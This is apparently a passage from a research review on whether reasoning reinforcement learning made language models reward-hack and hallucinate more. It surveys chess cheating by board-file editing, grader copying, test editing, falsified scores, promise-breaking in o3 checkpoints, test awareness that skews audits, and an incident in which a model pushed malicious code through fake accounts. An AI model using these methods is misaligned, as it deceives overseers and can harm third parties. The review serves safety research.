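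Every leading model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested hacked in most of the settings, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest average rates. So a model known for special-casing tests can rank among the best behaved on other tasks. All of these leading models were reasoning models, so the ranking can't show whether older ones behaved differently. The study also compares pairs of models from before and after reasoning training, including DeepSeek's, which the next section covers.

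### Palisade's chess experiment

In early 2025 Palisade Research gave models from both sides of the break the same chance to cheat. TIME reported that it told seven models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program much stronger than any human player or any of the models. The models could access the files that ran the game and write out their reasoning in a scratchpad. In one losing position, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that recorded the board to give itself a winning position. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that some models turned to Stockfish itself for help.

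Palisade ran hundreds of games with each model between January 10 and February 13, 2025:

| Model | Reasoning model | Games with an unprompted attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | none |
| o1-preview | yes | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | yes | 11% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | yes | none |
| o1 | yes | none |
| o3-mini | yes | none |

The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are better evidence of whether the models were inclined to cheat than a zero cheating rate on an ordinary benchmark would be. Both models had the access they needed and attempted to cheat when the researchers suggested it, so they were capable of trying. The gap between them and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance. If a model played 200 games without cheating, its true cheating rate was very probably below about 1.5%.

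The evidence about reasoning models as a group is much weaker, because three of the five didn't cheat either. If cheating were unrelated to reasoning training and two of the seven models cheated, both would be reasoning models 48% of the time, since five of the seven were. Hundreds of games per model provide a lot of evidence about each model, but the comparison between groups still includes only seven models.

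Later safeguards may explain the clean results for o1 and o3-mini. In preliminary tests, o1-preview cheated more often than in the final study. Palisade left those results out because the rate later dropped, and Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, thought OpenAI might have tightened the model's guardrails. He suggested it had tightened them further for o1 and o3-mini. If so, reasoning RL could have made all three OpenAI models more inclined to cheat, while later training hid the effect in two of them. OpenAI declined to comment, and the experiment can't test this explanation.

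Attempts were also much more common than successes. Only o1-preview hacked the game, in 6% of trials. Palisade probably underestimated R1's success rate of zero, because heavy demand made DeepSeek's service unstable and R1 had less time to think than o1-preview. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, called the numbers approximate because developers change their models without telling users.

The models in the chess experiment were instructed to beat Stockfish, which none of them could do honestly, so the experiment measured what they did when they could not reach the stated goal fairly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased its tests in a similar situation. The chess result is weaker evidence of how often models cheat on tasks they can do, which limits what it means for ordinary use.

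### Accident and intention

Reward hacking is much older than reasoning models. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) described it under that name more than four years before o1-preview came out. DeepMind cites a 2016 example in which a program played a boat-racing game that rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. Instead of finishing the race, it circled to hit the same blocks repeatedly. The boat also repeatedly caught fire, according to CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. In another task, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego block on another block, but they specified only that the bottom of the red block should be high off the floor, so flipping it over met the specification.

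Language models could already game their training before reasoning RL. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a form of specification gaming. Preference training can encourage it because people may rate agreeable but wrong replies highly. A chat model needs neither tools nor a visible scoring function to be sycophantic, so the lack of opportunity in the chat era mainly limited tampering with tests and graders.

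*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that newer hacks differ in kind from older ones. Earlier systems usually found hacks by trying actions at random, while recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then choose to exploit the evaluation. The essay suggests that RL could encourage this by making models more persistent and more willing to try unlikely solutions, or by directly rewarding hacks when the grading has flaws.

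METR's questioning of o3 partly supports the claim. After o3 planned the hack that copied the grader's answer, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that later models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

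These answers also came after the task, and a model that can recognize a hack when asked about it may not have considered the user's intention while working. o3's behavior under instructions not to cheat is stronger evidence, because the model already had those instructions when it made its plan. But METR could not rule out that o3 treated the tasks as a kind of game in which unconventional solutions were part of the challenge.

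People who took METR's tests understood well enough what METR wanted. They had a financial incentive to score highly, but METR knew of only one case in which a person hacked a task the way the models did. METR adds that people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

Comparing o3 with the boat-racing program exaggerates what reasoning RL changed. The program had no general knowledge of boats, races or designers, so it could not have known that it was cheating. GPT-4 could already have explained why copying the answer from a grader is wrong. The ability to understand instructions came with general language models, before September 2024. Reasoning RL may have changed how often a model acts against an instruction it understands, and testing that requires comparing reasoning models with chat models.

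### What was new

The basic behavior of reward hacking predates reasoning models. Even tampering with a programming test was not confined to models that reason at length, since METR found five hacks by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RE-Bench. However, this is not clean evidence about models without RL, because some people suspect that Anthropic had already trained this model with checkable rewards.

Detection also improved during the same period. In October 2025, METR's *MALT* (2025) reported that the organization had recently begun using language models as monitors and had lacked a set of labeled examples to check them against. MALT was meant to provide those examples. Before such monitoring, a failed hack or one that raised a score only modestly could easily pass unnoticed. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, missed a hack by its own system for speeding up graphics-processor programs. The system had reused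 an answer that the reference program left in memory, and outside researchers found the hack after the company released the results.

Reward hacking may also be easier to catch in reasoning models, because they write out more of their reasoning. METR designed a classifier to look for reward hacking in o3's private reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 earlier queries. Researchers reviewed the 15 highest-scoring cases and confirmed that they contained reasoning about reward hacking. An older model that hacked without writing down a plan would have left less evidence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models mention exploitable features of a task more often after reasoning RL, but could not tell whether the models also consider these features more often or only mention them more.

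Better detection can't fully explain the apparent increase in reward hacking. Palisade observed all seven models in the same experiment, and only two cheated without a hint. Some hacks were also easy to notice without a sensitive monitor, such as a program that appeared to finish almost instantly because it had disabled the timer. Older models seem to have produced few such hacks, though they also had few tasks that made them possible.

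The clearest change was in the form of reward hacking. By 2025, general-purpose models were reading scoring code, finding a flaw and exploiting it over several steps, sometimes after being explicitly told not to cheat. This required programming skill and file access as well as an inclination to cheat, so the new form is not by itself a sign of worse intentions.

Frequency probably rose too, at least with o3, but nobody measured the rise. METR had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more often than earlier models, but said it had not measured the overall frequency across models. It reported five hacks by Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the number of runs, so we can't calculate a rate to compare with o3's 30%. Anthropic later measured how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Claude 4 models hacked programming tasks, but all of these are reasoning models, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues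 note that Anthropic gave few details. The level and slope before September 2024 in the break equation are therefore unknown, and so is the size of any jump. Entering zero for the older models would make the jump look as large as the first measured rate, which for o3 could be 0.7% or 30%.

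## Whether reasoning training causes the changes

A reasoning model usually differs from its predecessor in more than reasoning RL, so a comparison is better evidence of what reasoning RL changed when more of the other training is the same. The table ranks the kinds of published comparisons from weakest to strongest.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
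| Products that a company released at different times | Little | Base model, data, every training stage, tools |
| Sibling models built on one base model | Pretraining | Every stage after pretraining |
| Checkpoints from one RL run | Base model and training method | Other abilities the model gained on the way |
| Two versions of one training experiment | Everything except the factor under study | Chance, and side effects of that factor |

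Outside researchers can usually afford to use the strongest design only on small open models. Evidence about leading models comes mostly from the designs in the first two rows, apart from one RL run whose checkpoints OpenAI made available for study.

### Reward hacking in sibling models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on the same tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task could be solved honestly, but the models also had access to files that made cheating possible, as they do in many public benchmarks. A set of rules flagged runs in which a model tampered with the grading, skipped required steps or used the grader's own files. In one task, DeepSeek's R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small predictive model. It read the script that checked submissions, worked out that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted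 invented scores with an empty file in place of the model.

METR's figures for o3 had no counterpart for older chat models. Thaman's results include three models without reasoning RL:

| Model | Reasoning model | Tasks solved | Hacking rate | Hacking rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | no | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
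| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | yes | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| o1 | yes | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | yes | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o3 | yes | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o4-mini | yes | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
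| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Greater skill does not explain the difference in hacking between reasoning and chat models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and R1-Zero solved almost the same share of tasks but R1-Zero hacked more than 20 times as often. However, three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two Claude 4.5 models, hacked as rarely as the chat models or less. Thaman groups these three with GPT-4o as "production-aligned", meaning that RL was only one part of a broader program of training for safety and helpfulness. Under that grouping, the model whose training relied more on reasoning RL has the higher hacking rate at every company. But in order of release, Anthropic's rates went from 0.6% to 3.9% and then to zero, so reasoning RL did not simply lead to more hacking among its models.

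DeepSeek's pair is the best controlled, because V3 and R1-Zero share a base model. The 95% interval for the hacking rate is 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. These intervals fit about 275 scored runs per model, which matches 240 single steps (10 instances of each of 24 steps) plus 35 longer chains. On that count, V3 hacked about twice and R1-Zero about 38 times, a gap far too large for chance. The finding that this gap appears in all four types of task is less reliable. Each type would have about 70 runs, so a single hack would be about 1.5%, but the published rates for V3 are between 0.4% and 0.8%.

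Even so, comparing the pair does not isolate the effect of reasoning RL. R1-Zero had none of the supervised fine-tuning and preference training that an assistant normally gets. Thaman says V3's post-training focused on supervised fine-tuning, which does not rule out some RL. R1-Zero may hack more because RL taught it to, or because it never had the training that teaches a model to behave like an assistant. The finished R1 had both kinds of training and would have helped separate these explanations, but it was not among the 13 models. Thaman therefore treats the result as strong evidence of an association, not as a clean test of RL.

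The gap also depends on the difficulty of the tasks. The harder versions have more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. On these, V3's rate rises to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%, so the ratio between them falls from 23 to less than 6, while the gap in percentage points grows from 13 to 18. Thaman also found that protecting the grading files and using stricter checks cut the average hacking rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss in tasks solved.

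### Factual accuracy in sibling models

The evidence on hallucination is more mixed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 reasoning models with counterparts that do not reason at length. It tested them on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, a larger and easier set of trivia questions, and grouped the reasoning models by training method. The table gives each counterpart's accuracy first, then the reasoning model's.

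| Reasoning model | Training | Counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | fine-tuning, then RL | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | fine-tuning, then RL | same model, reasoning off | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | fine-tuning, then RL | GLM-4-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | fine-tuning, then RL | its base model | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
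| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | its base model | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | its base model | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | its base model | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |

All four models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then RL gained accuracy on both TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The TriviaQA gains are well outside the noise. On SimpleQA only R1's gain is clear, because the other three are 0.6 to 1 point with a standard error of about half a point. The three models trained with RL alone lost accuracy in five of six comparisons. Another five were trained only by fine-tuning on long reasoning, mostly the outputs of stronger reasoning models, and each one's average accuracy over the two tests fell, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

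However, the groups also differ in what their models are compared with. All three RL-only models are compared with the base models they started from, but only one of the other four is. R1 is compared with a finished assistant, and Qwen3-32B is compared with itself with reasoning switched off, which measures the effect of reasoning at run time rather than the effect of training. These choices may explain some of the contrast between the groups.

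Accuracy and hallucination rate are also different measures, and both rose from o1 to o3. Accuracy can fall for reasons other than invented facts. Yao and colleagues found that RL-only models tended to repeat one flawed line of thought in different words, or to give a final answer that did not match their reasoning. MiMo-7B lost about two-thirds of its correct TriviaQA answers, and it seems more likely that it failed to finish its reasoning properly than that it lost that much knowledge.

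Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reached the opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They compared six pairs of models on three tests and found more hallucination in the reasoning models. In four of the pairs, the reasoning model had been trained on R1's outputs and had no RL of its own, and Yao and colleagues also found losses in models of that kind. The two studies conflict mainly over R1, which hallucinated more than V3 in Li and Ng's study but was more accurate than V3 in the other.

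Both results could be right, since the tests differ. SimpleQA and TriviaQA measure how many facts a model can recall. Two of Li and Ng's tests measure whether answers are truthful, and one of them, TruthfulQA, uses questions that invite popular falsehoods. In the third, the model judges which of two proposed answers is correct. R1 may recall more facts than V3 and still be easier to mislead. Li and Ng also examined 200 questions from the third test that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty reasoning steps. Because this sample includes only questions on which R1 did worse, it cannot show how often reasoning helped. Hu and colleagues present the disagreement between the two studies as unresolved.

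### Experiments on a single model

Testing the same model before and after training avoids the problem of mismatched siblings. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, did this with four small open models. They trained each on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. In both rounds of testing, they gave the models unanswerable questions, such as a problem with a necessary condition deleted, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know.

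After RL, all four models refused less often on all three sets of questions, and the refusal rate was 1% or less in eight of the 12 cases. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before RL and 8% after it. One of the sets had nothing to do with mathematics and asked things like where all aliens are located, so the effect had spread beyond the kind of problem used in training.

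Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with one change, replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Three of the four models declined between 70% and 99% of the unanswerable questions. The fourth, a small model specialized in mathematics, hardly improved on mathematics until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems mostly fell by 5 points or less. Both versions used the same base models, RL method and number of problems, so the difference must come from what the training rewarded. The tests did not include answerable factual questions, so the models may also decline many of those that they could have answered.

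In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of fabrication. They wrote 296 requests that each required a particular tool, such as a clock to tell the current time in a named town, but withheld the tool. They counted a response as a hallucination if the model invented a tool and its output instead of saying it had none. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two versions of RL on tool-using tasks, using the same data, rewards and settings. The model had to reason before acting in one version and acted directly in the other.

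| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination, no tool provided | Hallucination, irrelevant tool provided | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After RL without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After RL with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

RL on grade-school mathematics, which involved no tools, also made the model invent tools more often, and the rate rose steadily across checkpoints. The model's score on a standard instruction-following test fell by less than 3 points after the tool training, so it did not simply get worse at following instructions.

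Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step, more than RL in general, is linked to the increase. But the version trained with reasoning also learned more. Its score on the training task rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the version trained without it. The extra learning may explain some of the extra hallucination, and comparing the two versions at checkpoints with equal scores would help show whether it does. Turning on reasoning at run time had a smaller effect. With no tool provided, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, or from about 12 requests to 16, which could easily be chance. With an irrelevant tool provided, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8%.

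These results seem to show that RL makes models reason better and hallucinate more, but an audit of the literature found no study that establishes this for factual reliability. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, asked whether any study had shown one specified change making a model better at reasoning and less reliable on facts. A study passes if

Δ*R* > *δ*<sub>R</sub> and Δ*F* < −*δ*<sub>F</sub>

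where Δ*R* is the change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability. The two *δ* terms are the smallest changes that matter, which the researchers should choose in advance. The models must also start from the same base, differ only in the change under study and face the same questions, and both effects must be larger than the statistical uncertainty.

None of the 58 sources that Yu and colleagues reviewed in detail met their standard, and none would have met it even without the requirements for thresholds set in advance and measures of uncertainty. The comparison by Yao and colleagues fails because data, rewards and training methods vary together. The experiment by Yin and colleagues would come close to meeting the standard under a broader definition of hallucination, since a single change raised both the task score and the rate of fabrication. But Yu and colleagues treat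 calls to unavailable tools as failures of action, not of factual reliability. They say the sources' failure to meet the standard leaves the tradeoff unresolved and does not establish that reasoning training is harmless.

### Checkpoints from the o3 run

None of these experiments involved a leading model trained at full scale, but Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI studied four checkpoints from the RL run that went into o3. OpenAI had saved them before any safety training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* whether such a model does what its developer intends or what it believes the grader rewards. The two usually lead to the same behavior, so the researchers had to create a conflict between them.

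The researchers did this by changing the model's beliefs. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that described an invented situation as fact. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the reverse is true. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants, never how an AI model behaves, so the model has no behavior to imitate. Stating in the prompt what the grader rewards would have been easier, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

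Both copies then faced a programming task in which they had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

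Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The difference grew by 62 points between the two checkpoints, with a standard error of less than 5 points. The result also held on a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to avoid a penalty.

The model's honesty depended more on its beliefs about the grader as training went on, but this does not mean that the late checkpoint had become more dishonest. Even before it read the documents, it broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the belief that the grader rewards completion barely changed its behavior, while the belief that the grader rewards honesty did change it. The early checkpoint also broke the promise more often before it read either set of documents than after.

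Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They set the grader's supposed preference against those of users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 programming tests, grew from the early to the late checkpoint in all three pairings. Pairings without the grader changed little, which makes it less likely that the growth came only from later checkpoints being better at absorbing documents. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

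This comparison of checkpoints is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of sibling models, because every checkpoint comes from the same base model and the same run. Højmark and colleagues also considered other explanations, such as longer reasoning in later checkpoints, and found that none accounted well for the results. But they studied only one run of one model, and the earliest checkpoint comes from early in that run, so the grader's influence before any reasoning RL is unknown.

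In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI examined the model's written reasoning during the same run for metagaming, which it defines as reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored instead of about the task itself. In alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it was probably in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the RL included no tasks of that kind. Metagaming in general also rose on tests of ability. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because metagaming also increased on a task where reasoning length stayed about the same.

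Misbehavior did not always increase as the model reasoned more about grading. In one test, the model could give a safety board false copies of its private survey answers, and how often it did so fluctuated without a clear net change. Successful reward hacking in the training tasks remained very rare throughout the part of the run that OpenAI studied. In the task about falsifying reports, OpenAI found misaligned actions in 95.2% of the late checkpoint's runs but 0.7% of the released o3's. The checkpoints therefore provide good evidence of what RL did to the model, but little evidence of how often o3's users would have encountered misbehavior.

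### How rewards could cause the behavior

If only correct answers are rewarded, guessing gets more reward on average than admitting ignorance. A developer could instead give a reward of *b* for "I don't know", *r* for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. If the model's answers are right with probability *p*, the average reward for answering is *pr*. Training should then favor answering when *pr* is greater than *b* and abstaining when it is smaller. In ordinary reasoning RL, *b* is zero.

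In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this rule with small models on several tasks. In one, the model judges whether a program is correct or buggy. It receives a reward of *r* for answering "buggy" if it also gives an input on which the program fails. Tests cannot prove that a program is correct, so the model always receives *b* for answering "correct", even when the program is buggy. Before RL, one model found a failing input in 73.5% of its attempts. If the two rewards are equal, *pr*/*b* is 0.735, and training should teach the model to call buggy programs correct. If *r* is 1.5 times *b*, the ratio is 1.1, and training should teach it to look for bugs.

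The experiments largely followed the rule. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models in seven conditions, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended with a model that nearly always bluffed. Most runs well below 1 did. Some runs just below 1 did not, because the model improved at the honest task fast enough for honesty to become the better-rewarded choice. Rewarding honesty too heavily caused the opposite error: at a ratio of 3, two models called about half of all correct programs buggy. On a logic task, the researchers could still read the right verdict from the internal activity of a model that had learned to bluff, so training had changed the model's answers more than its ability to recognize the right verdict.

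Yu and colleagues had identified a missing test of whether rewards favor answering, which was to train the same base model with different rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov's work comes close to this test, but their tasks involve logic, code and mathematics rather than recalling facts.

Li and Ng propose a different mechanism. When a model rarely finds the correct answer, training becomes erratic, because most attempts give no signal and the few successes give a large one. To find the answer at all, the model has to keep trying varied outputs, including false ones. If it settles on one wrong answer, every attempt gets zero reward and training does not correct the error. This explains well why RL might leave errors uncorrected, but less well why a model would invent facts it did not invent before. Li and Ng also trained models with an added reward for reasoning steps that the evidence supports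 and a penalty for steps it contradicts. This reduced hallucination and improved mathematics scores, which is further evidence that RL can either increase or reduce hallucination.

Models can game rewards meant to reduce hallucination. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers used such rewards to reduce false statements, but models also learned to avoid errors by including less information. The researchers had to add countermeasures to keep the answers useful.

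RL can increase reward hacking for much the same reason it can favor guessing over abstaining. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a hard programming task pass 20% of the time and its attempts to edit the tests pass 90% of the time. Editing the tests earns more reward on average, so RL makes it more common. The model must try the hack at least occasionally for this to happen, because RL strengthens only behavior that appears among the model's attempts. The difference in average reward would also explain why Thaman found more hacking on harder tasks, where honest attempts fail more often but the shortcuts still work.

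Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has deliberately produced this effect. It trained two open models on programming tasks that rewarded any accepted solution, and both learned to rewrite the files containing the tests. When Højmark and colleagues repeated their programming-style experiment on these models, the grader's influence on one style choice had grown from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

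Exploitable graders probably don't fully explain o3's behavior, since successful hacks were so rare in the part of its training that OpenAI studied. Højmark and colleagues suggest that working out what a grader rewards is useful on almost any task, even for a model that then earns its reward honestly. RL could therefore strengthen this habit without ever rewarding a hack, and the habit would lead to cheating only when the model later encountered a grader it could exploit.

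### Reasoning RL or particular recipes

The experiments on small models suggest that particular training recipes cause the changes, rather than reasoning RL in general. Shi and colleagues reversed the loss of abstention by changing a tenth of the training problems, and Bottman and Oblomkov turned bluffing into honesty by changing the payoffs. Results from released models are consistent with this, since o1 abstained more than GPT-4o and the Claude 4.5 models hacked less than any chat model in Thaman's benchmark. But the simplest recipe, which rewards only correct answers, made all four of Shi and colleagues' models abstain less often, so developers who want a different result have to add something to the recipe.

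The evidence that reasoning training causes the change is weaker for reward hacking than for abstention. R1-Zero's high rate of reward hacking and the o3 checkpoints suggest that large-scale RL makes models attend more to the grader when no other training counteracts it. Nobody has published a comparison of two versions of a leading model that differ only in reasoning RL, so the share of hacking in released models that comes from RL can only be inferred.

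If recipes are the cause, the yes-or-no variable *D* in the break equation is too crude. It has the same value for o3's early and late checkpoints, although the grader's influence on promise-breaking differed by 62 points between them. If OpenAI had released the early checkpoint, an analyst using this measure would have found a much smaller break with the same training method and a similar release date.

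An analyst could replace *D* with the amount of RL. Suppose that each tenfold increase in RL adds 10 points to some error rate, and that three successive reasoning models have rates 5, 15 and 25 points above the old trend. A level shift fitted to all three would be 15 points, which is too high for the first and too low for the third. It would also predict 15 points for the next model, although another tenfold increase in RL would put that model 35 points above the trend. The slope-change term in the equation can capture such growth, but only if developers increase RL at a steady pace.

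The amount of RL is not enough on its own to explain a model's behavior, because two models trained with equal amounts can differ greatly if only one was rewarded for abstaining. Developers seldom publish how much RL they used or whether they rewarded abstaining, so an analyst usually has only the release dates. If the effect of reasoning RL builds up with training, a test for a jump at the first reasoning model could miss it, because o1-preview could lie on the old trend even if reasoning RL moved later models away from it.

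## Whether the early changes lasted in later models

If particular training recipes caused the early misbehavior, developers should have been able to reverse it by changing the recipes. Anthropic seems to have done so with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of writing expected test results into its code. According to the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models hard-coded answers 67% and 69% less often on average than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

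Reward hacking fell again with the next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) cites Anthropic's results on a set of programming tasks prone to reward hacking. A classifier flagged 14% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic also ran the models' code on hidden tests, which hard-coded answers usually fail, and by that measure the rate fell from 5% to 1%. Anthropic keeps these tasks private, but Gabor and colleagues found no reward hacking by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on their own benchmark.

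All of these are reasoning models, so the figures show a fall from a peak but not a return to the level of the older chat models. On Thaman's benchmark, which covers both periods, Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the two Claude 4.5 models hacked less than either, even on the harder versions of the tasks. This is the best evidence for a temporary disturbance, because Thaman gave the same tasks to models from before, during and after it. But this evidence covers only one company and one kind of misbehavior.

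### How an automated audit produces a score

Deception is harder to count than hard-coded answers, since no hidden test can reveal it. Anthropic measures it, along with other misbehavior, by automated auditing, which Leike describes in *Alignment is not solved*. An auditing model receives a scenario to investigate, for example that the model under test is a shopping assistant on the dark web, or that it faces imminent shutdown unless it harms people. The auditing model tries to get the model under test to misbehave, and a separate judging model rates the transcript. The tested model's score is the average of these ratings over many transcripts.

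Leike argues that the disturbance was temporary, largely because these scores improved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure of alignment Anthropic has.

The judge is one source of error. Gabor and colleagues report that when METR used a language model to look for reward hacking by GPT-5, the judge wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs and missed 16.7% of the hacks. With those error rates, a judge would flag 4.6% of runs from a model that never hacked and about 5.4% of runs from a model that hacked 1% of the time. Human reviewers therefore have to check the flagged runs before anyone can compare two models with low rates. Deception is probably harder to judge than reward hacking, because a hack leaves evidence in the code.

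The model under test may also behave better because it suspects a test. Suppose it suspects one in a share *a* of the conversations, and misbehaves at rate *m*₁ in those and *m*₂ in the rest. Then

measured rate = *a* *m*₁ + (1 − *a*) *m*₂

If *m*₁ is 1% and *m*₂ is 10%, a model that suspects a test in 20% of conversations has a measured rate of 8.2%. A later model with the same two rates that suspects a test in 80% of conversations has a measured rate of 2.8%. The measured rate has fallen by about two-thirds, but users would notice no difference because their conversations are not tests.

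With Opus 4.5, test awareness (*a*) and measured misbehavior both fell, so *m*₁ or *m*₂ must have fallen too. This inference holds only if Anthropic measured awareness accurately, but a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. Anthropic therefore also used white-box methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to estimate how much awareness affected the results.

The question came up again with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that this model would sabotage its users or developers. Its main objection was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed.

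### The newest results from Anthropic

The improvement did not continue steadily into 2026. In July the UK's AI Security Institute ran seven models on hacking exercises in simulated networks, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The other five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their combined runs.

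In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the software project of a real developer unconnected to the exercise. It used fake accounts to press for approval and kept trying after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious. Nobody approved the code. As in many cases of reward hacking, the model had first tried permitted methods and failed. The instructions for some exercises also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with those instructions.

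In October, Anthropic and the Institute published separate analyses of the incident. Both found that newer models misbehaved far less than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while the Institute can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized the evaluation. In terms of the formula above, they disagree about whether *m*₂ fell or *a* rose, and the measured rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

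However, models do not always behave better when they believe they are being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access, and the models discounted evidence that it was real. Their belief that nothing was real made harmful actions more likely. The earliest case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, about two months after the release of Opus 4.5, which had the best audit result in Leike's comparison.

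Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as these four. Such behavior was very rare among all transcripts, but the figure is not a useful rate because most transcripts gave the model no chance to break into anything. An early scan also missed one of the four incidents because it left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

### Reward hacking on harder work

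The strongest evidence against a return to earlier levels comes from tasks that models from 2024 could hardly have attempted. MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. According to METR (2026), current agents can complete such tasks that would take people weeks.

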